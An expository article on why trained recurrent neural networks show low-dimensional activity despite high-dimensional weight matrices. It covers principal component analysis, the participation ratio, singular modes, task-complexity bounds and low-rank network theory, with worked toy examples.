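# Low-dimensional activity in trained neural networks with high-dimensional weights

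## Activity and weights as two different spaces

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units that feed back on one another, so the network's state at one moment affects its state at the next. An algorithm trains the network by changing the strengths of its connections in many small steps until the output is close to a target. Engineers use these networks to process sequential data. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits because they can train a network on a task that an animal also performs and then inspect every unit and connection, which is rarely possible in a living brain.

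A trained network can be described by its activity, the values its units take over time as it performs its task, or by its weight matrix, the table of connection strengths between units. In many trained networks the activity varies along only a few independent directions, while the weight matrix has structure in almost as many directions as there are units. This mismatch seems odd because the weights produce the activity. It also matters for explaining how the network computes, because it is not obvious how the simple description (a few directions of activity) relates to the complete one (all the weights).

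### The network equation

The standard equation, which Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, use with an added noise term, is

τ dx/dt = −x + W r + B u, with r = tanh(x) and z = Y r.

For a network of N units, x is a list of N pre-activations, which are the units' summed inputs. The tanh function squeezes each pre-activation into the range from −1 to 1, and r is the list of the resulting post-activations, the signals that the units send. W is the N × N weight matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the strength with which unit j drives unit i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The external inputs u reach the units through the input weights B, and the readout weights Y turn r into the output z. The term −x is a leak that, on its own, would return every unit to zero at a rate set by the time constant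 τ. Krause and colleagues use a τ of 10 milliseconds and a time step of 1 millisecond, so each step moves x by a tenth of the right-hand side. After training, W, B and Y stay fixed, and only the inputs and the noise differ from trial to trial.

A two-unit example, the cross-wired network, shows how the model runs. Each unit drives the other with weight 1.9 and itself with weight 0.1, so W has the rows (0.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 0.1), and there is no input. If the network starts at x = (0.5, 0.1), r is about (0.46, 0.10) and W r is about (0.24, 0.89). Subtracting x from W r leaves (−0.26, 0.79), and adding a tenth of that to x moves the network to (0.47, 0.18). After ten steps, the two values differ by about 0.02. They then climb together until both settle near 1.9, where the leak and the recurrent drive cancel.

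### State space and principal components

State space has one axis per unit. The activity of the whole network at one moment is a point in this space, and over time the point traces a trajectory. For the cross-wired network the space is a plane, and the trajectory bends from (0.5, 0.1) towards the diagonal, then runs along it to (1.9, 1.9). That end point is an attractor, a state that activity moves towards and stays in. With 100 units the space has 100 axes, but the same geometry applies. Trajectories in brains and models often keep to a small part of the space. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, attribute this to correlation between neurons, because when the responses of different neurons rise and fall together, the population can express only a restricted set of patterns.

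Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the visited points spread out most. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the method as subtracting each unit's mean, computing the covariance of every pair of units across all times and task conditions, and taking the eigenvectors of the resulting N × N matrix. These eigenvectors are the principal components (PCs). They are at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the activity along it.

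Suppose a network with two units visits four states: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The variance is 4 along the diagonal where the two activities are equal and 0.25 across it. The first principal component therefore lies along this diagonal, and describing each state by its position on it, a single number, keeps 94% of the total variance.

PCA ranks directions only by variance, so the share of variance an analyst discards doesn't show how much of the *computation* is lost. PCA also counts the dimensions of the flat space that the data span, which can exceed the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. A single angle locates any point on a ring, for example, but PCA gives the ring two components because it spans a plane. Bayones and colleagues therefore use "subspace" for what a linear method returns and reserve "manifold" for a possibly curved set of states that recurs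 across data sets and demonstrably constrains the activity.

### Rank and singular modes

For weights, we instead count the independent directions that the matrix can produce as output. This number is the matrix's rank. A matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank one because both entries of its output equal the sum of the two activities in r, so every output lies on the diagonal. The cross-wired matrix has rank two because its outputs can point anywhere in the plane. In a network of three units, a matrix whose third row is the sum of the first two has rank at most two, so all its outputs lie in a single plane of the three-dimensional space.

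Rank is a brittle number. Add a tiny random amount to each entry of a rank-one matrix and it will almost certainly have full rank, though its outputs hardly change. Training usually starts from random weights, so the strict rank of a trained matrix is rarely informative. The singular value decomposition gives a graded alternative by writing any square matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, the singular modes:

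W = s₁w₁v₁ᵀ + s₂w₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_N w_N v_Nᵀ.

Each v is an input pattern across the units, each w is an output pattern, and each singular value s is the strength of a mode. The v patterns all have length one and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the w patterns. To apply a mode to the activity r, we multiply the overlap of r with v by s, then scale w by the result.

The cross-wired matrix splits into a first mode with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), of strength 2, and a second with the rows (−0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.9), of strength 1.8. The first mode depends on the sum of the two activities and pushes both units the same way. The second depends on their difference and pushes against that difference. Krause and colleagues measure a mode's share of the weights' variance by the square of its strength, or singular value. By this measure, the first mode here holds 55% of the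 variance and the second 45%. A matrix is close to low-rank if its singular values drop steeply after the first few, while a slow decline means that many modes have comparable strength.

### Why the two dimensions can differ

So the cross-wired network has two modes of almost equal strength, but its activity soon runs along a single line. This is possible because the weight matrix is a rule for every state, including those the network never reaches, while activity consists only of the states it visits. The second mode drives the state onto the diagonal, where the difference between the units is zero and the mode contributes nothing.

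Krause and colleagues found the same combination in trained networks of 100 units. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity, while the singular values of W declined slowly.

*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes activity and connectivity in separate spaces. In activity space, each axis is the activity of one neuron and each point is a state of the network. In connectivity space, each axis is an incoming or outgoing weight and each point is a neuron. The two spaces are related because each column of the weight matrix W is also a direction in activity space. Column j gives the input that unit j sends to the whole network per unit of its activity, so for an activity vector r, W r is the sum of the columns, each weighted by the activity of its unit. Even if W has a hundred independent columns,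 W r spans at most ten dimensions when r stays within a ten-dimensional subspace. Low-dimensional activity can therefore sustain itself in a network with a high-rank weight matrix, though this does not explain why training would produce such a network.

Low-dimensional weights can also accompany high-dimensional activity. If W is zero, x follows the input with a lag, so the activity has as many dimensions as the input supplies even though the matrix has rank zero. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025) show in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* that activity can also be high-dimensional when a few strong modes dominate the matrix, if the input is high-dimensional. Neither the dimension of the weights nor that of the activity determines the other, and any account of how they are related must include the input.

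### What a mechanistic explanation has to provide

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute everything it will do, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this complete knowledge of the parts does not amount to understanding. An explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains and still be right about how that thing works. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own.

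Philosophers of science define mechanisms more strictly. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) analyses a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. Among the later definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), James Woodward's is the most useful for networks. It requires organised parts, each with a rule of behaviour that survives intervention and can be changed independently of the other rules. It also requires a representation from which one can work out how the output would vary if a part or its input were altered. Individual weights trivially meet the independence condition, but a 100-unit network has 10,000 of them, too many for such a representation to be usable. A handful of PCs would be few enough, but a PC is a direction in a record of activity, and it is far from clear that such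 a direction counts as a part of a mechanism.

For a recurrent network, these demands mean that an explanation must specify which variables the network computes, how each variable changes from one moment to the next, which weights produce those changes, and what effect an intervention would have. The gap between activity and weights makes each of these harder to provide.

A direction of large variance in activity may not correspond to a variable the network uses. Bayones and colleagues note that the leading principal components often reflect only how far a trial has progressed, which is the same in every condition, while other components carry the quantities that matter for the task. PCA can provide evidence for at most the first of three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, set for activity to represent a property: the activity must correlate with the property, removing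 that information must harm performance, and inserting false information must cause the corresponding mistake.

The remaining demands are easiest to see by comparing the cross-wired network with two others. All three have the same equation and no input.

| Network | Rows of W | Singular values | From (0.5, 0.5) it goes to | From (0.6, −0.4) it goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-wired | (0.1, 1.9), (1.9, 0.1) | 2, 1.8 | (1.9, 1.9) | (1.9, 1.9) |
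| Uniform | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 | (1.9, 1.9) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| Self-exciting | (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2, 2 | (1.9, 1.9) | (1.9, −1.9) |

On the diagonal, all three networks follow the same update rule, τ dm/dt = −m + 2 tanh(m), where m is the common value of the two units. The rule describes exactly how m changes, but the wiring can't be inferred from it. In the self-exciting network, the units are not even connected to each other. Explanatory faithfulness doesn't distinguish the three networks either if it is checked only on diagonal states, because there they agree at every intermediate step.

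Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, distinguish a dynamical mechanism, which is the flow of trajectories that carries out the task, from a circuit mechanism, which is the structure in the connections that produces the flow. Knowing the dynamical mechanism may not be enough to identify the circuit mechanism. Langdon, Genkin and Engel observe that two networks trained on the same task may have similar low-dimensional responses but different connectivity. Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, explain how quite different circuit structures can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics in models whose units communicate by spikes, although they add that each structure places some constraints on the dynamics and on the properties of single neurons.

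The toy networks differ in how they respond to a perturbation. When the state is pushed off the diagonal to (0.6, −0.4), the self-exciting network ends up in a different state, while the cross-wired and uniform networks both return. Near the origin, the cross-wired network closes the gap between its units almost three times as fast as the uniform one, because its second mode adds to the leak. That mode affects the network's recovery even though it is invisible in undisturbed activity along the diagonal. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, ask whether the weaker modes in trained networks also make a contribution of their own. This has been unclear, and researchers often treat those modes as residual complexity.

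Researchers disagree about whether explanations of cognition need to include connections. In *Two views on the cognitive brain*, Barack and Krakauer contrast a "Sherringtonian" view, which explains cognition through specific neurons and their connections, with a "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it through the state spaces of whole populations. They argue that the Sherringtonian view has limited resources for explaining cognition. Langdon, Genkin and Engel reply, in effect, that a low-dimensional picture without an underlying circuit is only a description and cannot generate testable predictions. That seems too strong, since an update rule does predict what happens along the states it covers. But they are right about changes to the network itself, because nobody can predict the effect of cutting a connection from a rule that does not include connections.

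Researchers study the gap between low-dimensional activity and high-dimensional weights in several ways. They measure activity with tools such as the participation ratio, an estimate of the effective number of dimensions, to find how large the gap is and how much the answer depends on the method. Theorists derive the activity that known weights must produce. Studies of learning examine why training leads to this gap, and researchers remove parts of the weight matrix to test which parts the task requires. Analysis of the leading components of activity shows how much of a computation researchers can infer from activity alone. Experiments on feedforward networks and language models test whether high-variance directions are also the important ones when there is no recurrence. In brains, where the weights are mostly unknown, researchers ask whether recorded activity is enough to infer the circuit.

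## How the number of dimensions is measured

PCA turns a record of activity into a list of variances, one for each principal component, and most dimension counts summarize this list. For example, Krause and colleagues counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance in their 100-unit networks and found fewer than ten. This count depends on the cut-off, and preparing the data differently could also have changed it.

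### Variance thresholds and the participation ratio

The simplest count is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90% or 95%. The participation ratio (PR) needs no cut-off. If the variances along the components are λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_N, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²).

Three equal variances give a PR of 3, and a single nonzero variance gives 1. The variances of 4 and 0.25 from the four-state example give about 1.1. Multiplying all the variances by the same factor leaves the PR unchanged.

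In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) favour the PR because it is easy to handle mathematically. It can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues, by dividing the square of the summed variances of the units by the sum of the squares of all entries in the covariance matrix. Weak correlations matter because their squares add up over many pairs of units. A hundred uncorrelated units with a variance of 1 have a PR of 100. If every pair has a covariance of 0.1, the squares of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries add 99 to a denominator of 100, and the PR falls to about 50. In *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025) also point out that small correlations can have a crucial effect on the PR of a large network.

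The two kinds of count often roughly agree. Gao and colleagues found that, for several typical lists of variances, a number of components equal to the PR captures 80% to 90% of the total variance. For example, if each variance is 80% of the one before, the PR is 9. The first nine components then capture 87% of the variance, while capturing 90% takes 11 components and 95% takes 14.

The participation ratio (PR) and a threshold count can give very different results. If one component has a variance of 90 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the PR is about 1.2. One component accounts for 90% of the total variance, but reaching 95% takes 51. Because the PR squares the variances, the small ones have little effect on it, whereas a threshold count adds one for every component needed to reach the target, however small its variance.

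Long tails of small variances occur in recurrent networks. *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* (Hu and Sompolinsky, 2022) analyzes linear networks driven by noise. When the coupling is at 90% of the strength that makes the activity unstable, a network of 100 units has some variance in all 100 directions but a PR of only 3.6. Close to that strength, the variances fall off roughly as the component's rank to the power −3/2. If 1,000 variances followed this law exactly, the PR would be 5.4, but it would take 110 components to account for 95% of the variance.

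### Choices that change the count

All these numbers also depend on the analyst's choices. One choice is whether to use the pre-activations x or the post-activations r. Suppose that the pre-activations of three units are always m, 2m and 3m, where m varies. These states lie on a straight line, so their PR is 1. But tanh compresses large values more than small ones, so the post-activations lie on a curve and their PR is above 1. *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* (Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar, 2023) calculates the size of this effect in large networks with random weights. As the weights become very strong, the PR approaches 6.0% of the number of units for pre-activations and 12.6% for post-activations. For 1,000 units, the same activity would have about 60 dimensions by the first measure and 126 by the second.

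Many analysts also z-score the data, dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation so that a few very active units don't dominate. With two independent units whose variances are 100 and 1, this raises the PR from 1.02 to 2. Z-scoring can also lower the PR. Suppose two of ten units have large, independent activity, and the other eight are faint copies of one of them. The PR of the raw data is close to 2. After z-scoring, nine of the units have identical activity, and the PR drops to 1.2.

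Small samples usually make the PR too low. Gao and colleagues considered P random activity patterns in a very large population from which an experimenter records M neurons. The expected PR is P/(1 + P/M). For 50 patterns, the true value is 50, but recording 50 neurons gives 25 and recording 500 gives about 45. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) reports that the estimated dimension also rises steadily as trials are added. This problem is easy to overlook in a simulated network, where a single trial supplies thousands of time steps that count for far fewer independent samples because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

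Noise raises the measured number of dimensions. Suppose 100 units carry a signal in two directions, with a variance of 50 along each, so the PR is 2. If every unit also has independent noise with a variance of 1, the PR rises to 7.5 and the number of components needed for 95% of the variance rises from 2 to 90. Averaging over ten trials reduces the noise variance to 0.1, which lowers the PR to 2.4 and the number of components to 45. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) presents a version of the PR that corrects for the limited number of units and stimuli, and an extension that also removes the bias from noise.

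Finally, the measured number of dimensions depends on which trials are included. A single stimulus evokes only some of the network's possible states, so pooling trials from several stimuli usually raises the PR. Some analysts then subtract the time course that all conditions share, as Gao and colleagues did with their own recordings. If this shared component has a variance of 80 and two task-related directions have variances of 10 each, subtracting it raises the PR from about 1.5 to 2. Two papers could therefore report quite different numbers of dimensions for the same network, and comparing networks means little unless the analyst has treated both in the same way.

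### The limit set by the task

Gao and colleagues compared 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys and found that the recordings typically had far fewer dimensions than neurons. They suggest that activity can't occupy many dimensions if it changes smoothly and the task has few parameters. This explanation doesn't refer to how the neurons are wired.

The length of a trial, T, limits how many dimensions its activity can have. The limit depends on the correlation time τ_c, which is the time the activity pattern takes to change appreciably. This is a property of the recorded activity and differs from the time constant τ in the network equation. If the network held each pattern for τ_c and then jumped to an unrelated one, it would visit T/τ_c patterns and have that many dimensions. Real activity changes gradually, which introduces a numerical factor. When the similarity between the patterns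 at two moments falls off as a Gaussian function of the time between them, the limit is √(2/π) × T/τ_c, or about 0.8 T/τ_c. This formula is an approximation for trials much longer than τ_c, and it is slightly too low for short ones.

Each additional task parameter multiplies the limit. In a task where a monkey reaches in any direction around a circle, the second parameter is the angle, which has a range of 2π. If the activity pattern changes appreciably over an angle Δ, the limit becomes

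NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ_c) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τ_c Δ).

Gao and colleagues call this quantity the neural task complexity (NTC). For M recorded neurons, they prove that PR ≤ min(M, NTC).

The proof uses a table of the similarity between the activity patterns at every pair of task moments. Apart from an overall factor, this table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix of the neurons, so it gives the same PR. Its diagonal entries fix the numerator of the PR, while the off-diagonal entries only add to the denominator. Gao and colleagues remove structure from the table in steps, for example by setting the similarity between distant moments to zero, and show that no step can lower the PR. The final table keeps only the similarity between neighbouring moments and angles, and its PR is the upper limit.

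Gao and colleagues tested the bound on motor cortex recordings from two monkeys that reached to eight targets. For monkey H, T was 600 ms, τ_c was 126 ms and Δ was 1.82 radians, so the limit was 2,400/(126 × 1.82), or 10.5. The PR of its 109 neurons was 7.1. For monkey G, the limit was 8.6 and the PR of 42 neurons was 4.6. When they analysed single reaches, or all angles at a single moment, discarding a large share of the neurons hardly changed the dimension. Longer stretches of a reach had more dimensions. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all 500 million neurons in motor cortex would not raise the PR above the limit.

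Gao and colleagues conclude that this activity is as high-dimensional as the task and its smoothness allow. That is generous for monkey G, whose PR is only a little over half the limit. But they are right that the number of neurons is a poor standard for judging PR. A PR of 7.1 is small compared with 109 neurons, yet it is about two-thirds of a limit of 10.5.

The same applies to networks trained on laboratory tasks. Suppose a task has four conditions and one-second trials, and the network's activity has a correlation time of 200 ms. Each condition allows about four dimensions, so all four together allow about 16, whether the network has 100 units or 10,000. Finding ten dimensions in such a network would therefore tell us little about its weights. A richer task raises the limit, which Gao and colleagues estimate at about 25 for reaches to any point on a sphere.

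However, the argument takes the smoothness of the activity as given. In a recurrent network, the weights help determine how quickly the activity changes and how different two stimuli must be to evoke different patterns. Training could therefore lower the dimension by making the activity smoother. The dimension would then be close to its limit even though the weights had helped set that limit.

A PR far below both the NTC and the number of units must be explained by the circuit. Gao and colleagues built an example, a linear network of 400 units that amplifies signals as they pass along a hidden chain. Its activity changes quickly, so the NTC, which limits the PR, is 102 over 800 time steps. But the PR is only 40, because most of the variance accumulates in the patterns near the end of the chain.

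### Curved sets and chaotic attractors

The intrinsic dimension of a set of states is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state in it. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, although it spans two linear dimensions. For other curves the difference can be much larger. Suppose ten units have the activities cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 5θ and sin 5θ. The angle θ still determines the whole state, but as it runs from 0 to 2π all ten variances are equal, so the participation ratio (PR) is 10. Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons whose activity lay on a randomly curved two-dimensional surface, and the PR was 26.

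| Set of states | PR | PCs for 95% of variance | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed curve with five frequencies | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cloud with one variance of 90 and a hundred of 0.1 | 1.2 | 51 | 101 |
| Two-dimensional signal in 100 units, noise variance 1 | 7.5 | 90 | 2 without the noise |

The PR can therefore be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension. Estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rely on the distances between neighbouring points, because a small enough patch of a curved surface is almost flat. At that scale, even weak noise can distort the estimates by scattering the points in every direction. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* reports this weakness in TwoNN, a popular method, and proposes a local version of the PR that resists noise.

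Another possibility is to measure the dimension of the attractor on which the activity ends up. Researchers estimate it from the Lyapunov exponents, which are the rates at which small displacements from a trajectory grow or shrink. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … are the exponents in descending order, the sum of the first k is the growth rate of a small k-dimensional volume of states. The attractor dimension is the k at which growth and shrinkage balance. The Kaplan–Yorke formula allows for fractions:

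D = j + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_j)/|ℓ_{j+1}|,

where j is the largest number of exponents whose sum is not negative. For exponents of 0.5, 0, −0.2 and −0.8, the running sums are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.5. So j is 3, and D is 3 + 0.3/0.8, or about 3.4.

Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, derived the full set of Lyapunov exponents for a large network with random weights. The attractor dimension is the same for pre-activations and post-activations because it does not change under a smooth, reversible change of variables, but the participation ratio (PR) differs between the two. As the weights got stronger over the range Clark examined, the PR kept rising, while the attractor dimension levelled off and, in a version of the model with coarse time steps, began to fall. In continuous time, the attractor dimension stays below about a tenth of the number of units.

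In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) compared the two measures in random networks where a few connections are far stronger than the rest. Near the onset of chaos, making the strongest connections more extreme lowered the PR less than the other measure. Xie and colleagues expected this because variance can be spread over many directions even when only a few of them are unstable.

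These random networks are chaotic, whereas many trained networks settle into steady behavior. If a network settles at a stable point, all its Lyapunov exponents are negative and its attractor dimension is zero, however many directions its activity passed through on the way. If it settles into a steady oscillation, the dimension is one. When a network computes before it settles, the attractor dimension therefore leaves out most of the activity that needs explaining.

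### Counting the dimensions of the weights

For a weight matrix, the squared singular values take the place of the variances:

PR_W = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + … + s_N⁴).

The singular values are squared because the variances of the recurrent input W r along its principal components would be s₁², s₂² and so on if the post-activations had a variance of 1 in every direction. PR_W is thus the dimension that the recurrent input would have if the activity were completely unstructured. The cross-wired network, with singular values of 2 and 1.8, has a PR_W of 1.98, while its activity along the diagonal has a PR of 1.

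A random matrix has full rank, but its PR_W is below the maximum. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) gives it as half the number of units. A random matrix for 100 units therefore has a PR_W of about 50, and about 61 of its modes are needed to reach 95% of the summed squares. These numbers, rather than 100, are the baseline for judging whether a trained matrix of that size is high-dimensional.

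Clark and colleagues applied the measure to the connections among 18,028 neurons in the central brain of a fruit fly. PR_W was about 3,200, or 0.18 of the number of neurons, compared with about 9,000 for a random matrix of the same size. They call the wiring low-rank because PR_W is small relative to the size of the network. Much of the literature reserves the term for matrices with a few modes, and the fly's wiring has far too many to qualify.

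### What a count allows us to infer

The PR of the pre-activations x can set a lower bound on the rank of the recurrent weights W. In a noiseless network with constant input, the leak removes any part of x that the recurrent drive and the input do not replenish. Once the initial state has faded, x varies only in directions that W can produce, so a PR of 12 means that W has a rank of at least 12. If the inputs vary, each input channel could account for one of those dimensions. The bound doesn't hold for post-activations, because tanh can add dimensions.

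A low dimension count puts no upper limit on the rank, as the cross-wired network illustrates. A low PR can show that the activity has fewer dimensions than the task and its smoothness would allow, but only if the analyst has calculated that limit.

The count also leaves out which directions the activity occupies and how the rest of the network uses them. In the earlier example, with one variance of 90 and a hundred of 0.1, the PR of the activity is 1.2 regardless of the readout weights. If those weights multiply the large component by 1 and one of the small components by 100, the large component contributes a variance of 90 to the output and the small one contributes 1,000.

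## What theory says when the weights are given

When the weights are known, theorists can calculate how many dimensions the activity will have instead of measuring it. The easiest case is a low-rank network, whose weight matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied such networks in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* because several older methods for building networks produce them. In Hopfield's model of memory, for example, each stored item adds one rank-one matrix to the weights.

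### Low-rank networks

A matrix of rank R has the form

W = (m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ)/N.

Each n is an input pattern and each m is an output pattern, as in a singular mode, so W r is always a weighted sum of the R output patterns.

Suppose the network also receives one signal u through the input weights b. Let x⊥ be the part of x at right angles to b and to all the output patterns. Neither the recurrent drive nor the input reaches this part, so only the leak acts on it:

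τ dx⊥/dt = −x⊥.

The part of the activity x that lies outside the span of the input vector b and the R output patterns shrinks exponentially from any starting value. With a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds, less than 1% of it remains after 50 milliseconds. From then on, x effectively stays within the span, which has R + 1 dimensions, plus one for each further input channel. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) note in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that this result holds for networks of any size and any choice of patterns.

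In a network of rank one, x has the form κm + qb once x⊥ has faded. Putting this into the network equation and matching the terms in m and in b gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(κmᵢ + qbᵢ) and τ dq/dt = −q + u.

The second equation makes q a smoothed copy of the input. The first describes the entire effect of the recurrent weights, and its latent variable κ is a single number. Because κ and q together determine the state of all N units, a network of 100 units reduces to one equation with a known input.

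Without input, q is zero. For small κ, tanh(κmᵢ) is close to κmᵢ, and the first equation becomes τ dκ/dt ≈ (ρ − 1)κ, where ρ = mᵀn/N is the overlap between the two patterns. Weak activity dies away if ρ is below 1. If ρ is above 1, the activity grows until the flattening of tanh stops it, at a positive or negative κ depending on where it started. The uniform two-unit network has m = (1, 1) and n = (2, 2), so its overlap is 2 and its equation is τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ). The cross-wired and self-exciting networks follow the same equation on the diagonal.

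Input can produce activity along m even when m and n are at right angles. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to design a rank-one network that responds to stimulus A but not to stimulus B. They set m equal to the readout weights and n equal to the input pattern of A. Random patterns in a large network are nearly at right angles, so stimulus B has almost no overlap with n and leaves κ near zero. The activity is then one-dimensional, because the state moves only along B's input pattern, and the output stays near zero. Stimulus A raises κ, so the state moves along m as well as along A's input pattern, which makes the activity two-dimensional and produces a response.

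If the units are linear, even fewer details of the weights matter. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) derives the two-variable equation for a linear network of rank one, and the weights enter it only through two numbers, the overlaps of n with m and with b. The output depends on two more, the overlaps of the readout weights with m and with b. In a network of 100 units, m, n, b and the readout weights have 400 entries in total, but these four overlaps determine how the output depends on the input.

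Low rank limits the number of latent variables but not how complicated their behaviour can be. Beiran and colleagues divided the units into populations, each with its own statistics for the entries of m, n and b. They found that, without input, a large network with a single population has at most two stable resting states, whatever its rank. With enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system.

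### Adding a random part

Training usually starts from random weights, so an exactly low-rank matrix is a poor model of a trained one. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic therefore added a random matrix to the rank-one piece, giving a sum with full rank. The random entries have mean zero and variance g²/N, and they are independent of m and n.

The entries of the random part are also much larger. A typical random weight has size g/√N, whereas an entry of the rank-one piece is about 1/N. In a network of 3,500 units with g near 1, the random weights are about 60 times larger, so the rank-one piece is hard to see by looking at individual weights. It still matters because its contributions add up. When the activity resembles n, the small terms in a unit's input all have the same sign, while the large random terms mostly cancel.

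Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic calculated the activity for large N by averaging over the possible random parts. The average input to unit i is κmᵢ plus its external input, just as it is without the random part. The random part scatters the state around this average into the other directions. It also weakens the units' response to further input, which lowers κ, and it makes the activity chaotic if g is large enough. The chaos can coexist with a nonzero κ, and the state then fluctuates in many dimensions around a mean that lies along m. When they simulated 3,500 units responding to a step of input, the two leading principal components lay in the plane of m and the input pattern, as the theory predicts. The random part added activity in the remaining directions, and this activity grew quickly with g.

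Deleting connections has a similar effect to adding random ones. In *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Herbert and Ostojic (2022) removed a random fraction of the entries of a rank-one weight matrix W, which makes it formally full-rank. They tracked how this changed its eigenvalues, the factors by which W multiplies the patterns whose direction it preserves. A pattern grows from the silent state if the real part of its eigenvalue is above 1. In one of their networks, with 1,000 units and an overlap of 4 between m and n, the intact matrix has one eigenvalue of 4 and the rest are zero. By their formulas, removing half the connections lowers the large eigenvalue to 2 and spreads the others over a disc of radius 0.25, so one pattern can still grow and the rest still decay. The large eigenvalue stays above 1 until three-quarters of the connections are gone.

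### One input signal in a random network

In both of these cases a low-rank structure lies hidden in a full-rank matrix. But activity can be low-dimensional without any such structure. Take a linear network that runs in discrete steps,

x(t+1) = W x(t) + b u(t),

where the entries of W are independent random numbers with variance g²/N, g is below 1, b has length one, and u is white noise, a fresh random number with variance 1 at every step. Working backwards from the present state gives

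x(t) = b u(t−1) + Wb u(t−2) + W²b u(t−3) + …

Each past input lies along its own pattern. The first pattern, b, has length one. Each entry of Wb is a sum of N random terms and has variance g²/N, so the squared length of Wb, summed over its N entries, is about g². Every further multiplication by W shrinks the squared length by another factor of g². It also turns the pattern in a new random direction, which in a large network is nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. The patterns are therefore the principal components of the activity, with variances 1, g², g⁴ and so on, or g^(2k) after k multiplications. These variances add up to 1/(1 − g²) and their squares to 1/(1 − g⁴), so

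PR = (1 − g⁴)/(1 − g²)² = (1 + g²)/(1 − g²).

For g = 0.5, the activity has a PR of 1.7, and 3 components are needed to reach 95% of the variance. For g = 0.9, the PR is 9.5, and 15 components are needed. The activity's PR does not depend on the number of units. With 1,000 units and g = 0.5, it is still 1.7, while the weights have a PR_W of about 500.

The activity is low-dimensional here because the network receives only one signal and its response to past input decays. Ten independent signals with random input weights would raise the PR to about 17 at g = 0.5. A network with few input channels and a short memory will therefore have low-dimensional activity even before training. In such a network, low-dimensional activity is no evidence that the weights have become low-rank.

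### Noise in every unit

The PR is much higher if every unit receives its own independent noise. For the same random matrix and discrete steps, Zavatone-Veth (2026) showed in *Stationary covariance spectra of discrete-time non-normal random recurrent dynamics* that the PR is N(1 − g⁴) for large N. With 1,000 units, that is 938 for g = 0.5 and 344 for g = 0.9, against 1.7 and 9.5 for a single signal. Stronger weights raise the PR when there is one signal, because more of its echoes survive, but lower it when the noise already fills every direction, because the network amplifies some directions more than others.

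Independent noise makes the activity of even a rank-one network high-dimensional. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) derives the covariance matrix of a linear network with W = kmnᵀ, where m and n now have length one and k is the strength of the only mode. If a single noise signal enters through a pattern b, the activity stays in the plane of m and b. If each unit receives independent noise, the activity has some variance in all N directions. These variances are equal except for two, one larger and one smaller, whose directions lie in the plane of m and n.

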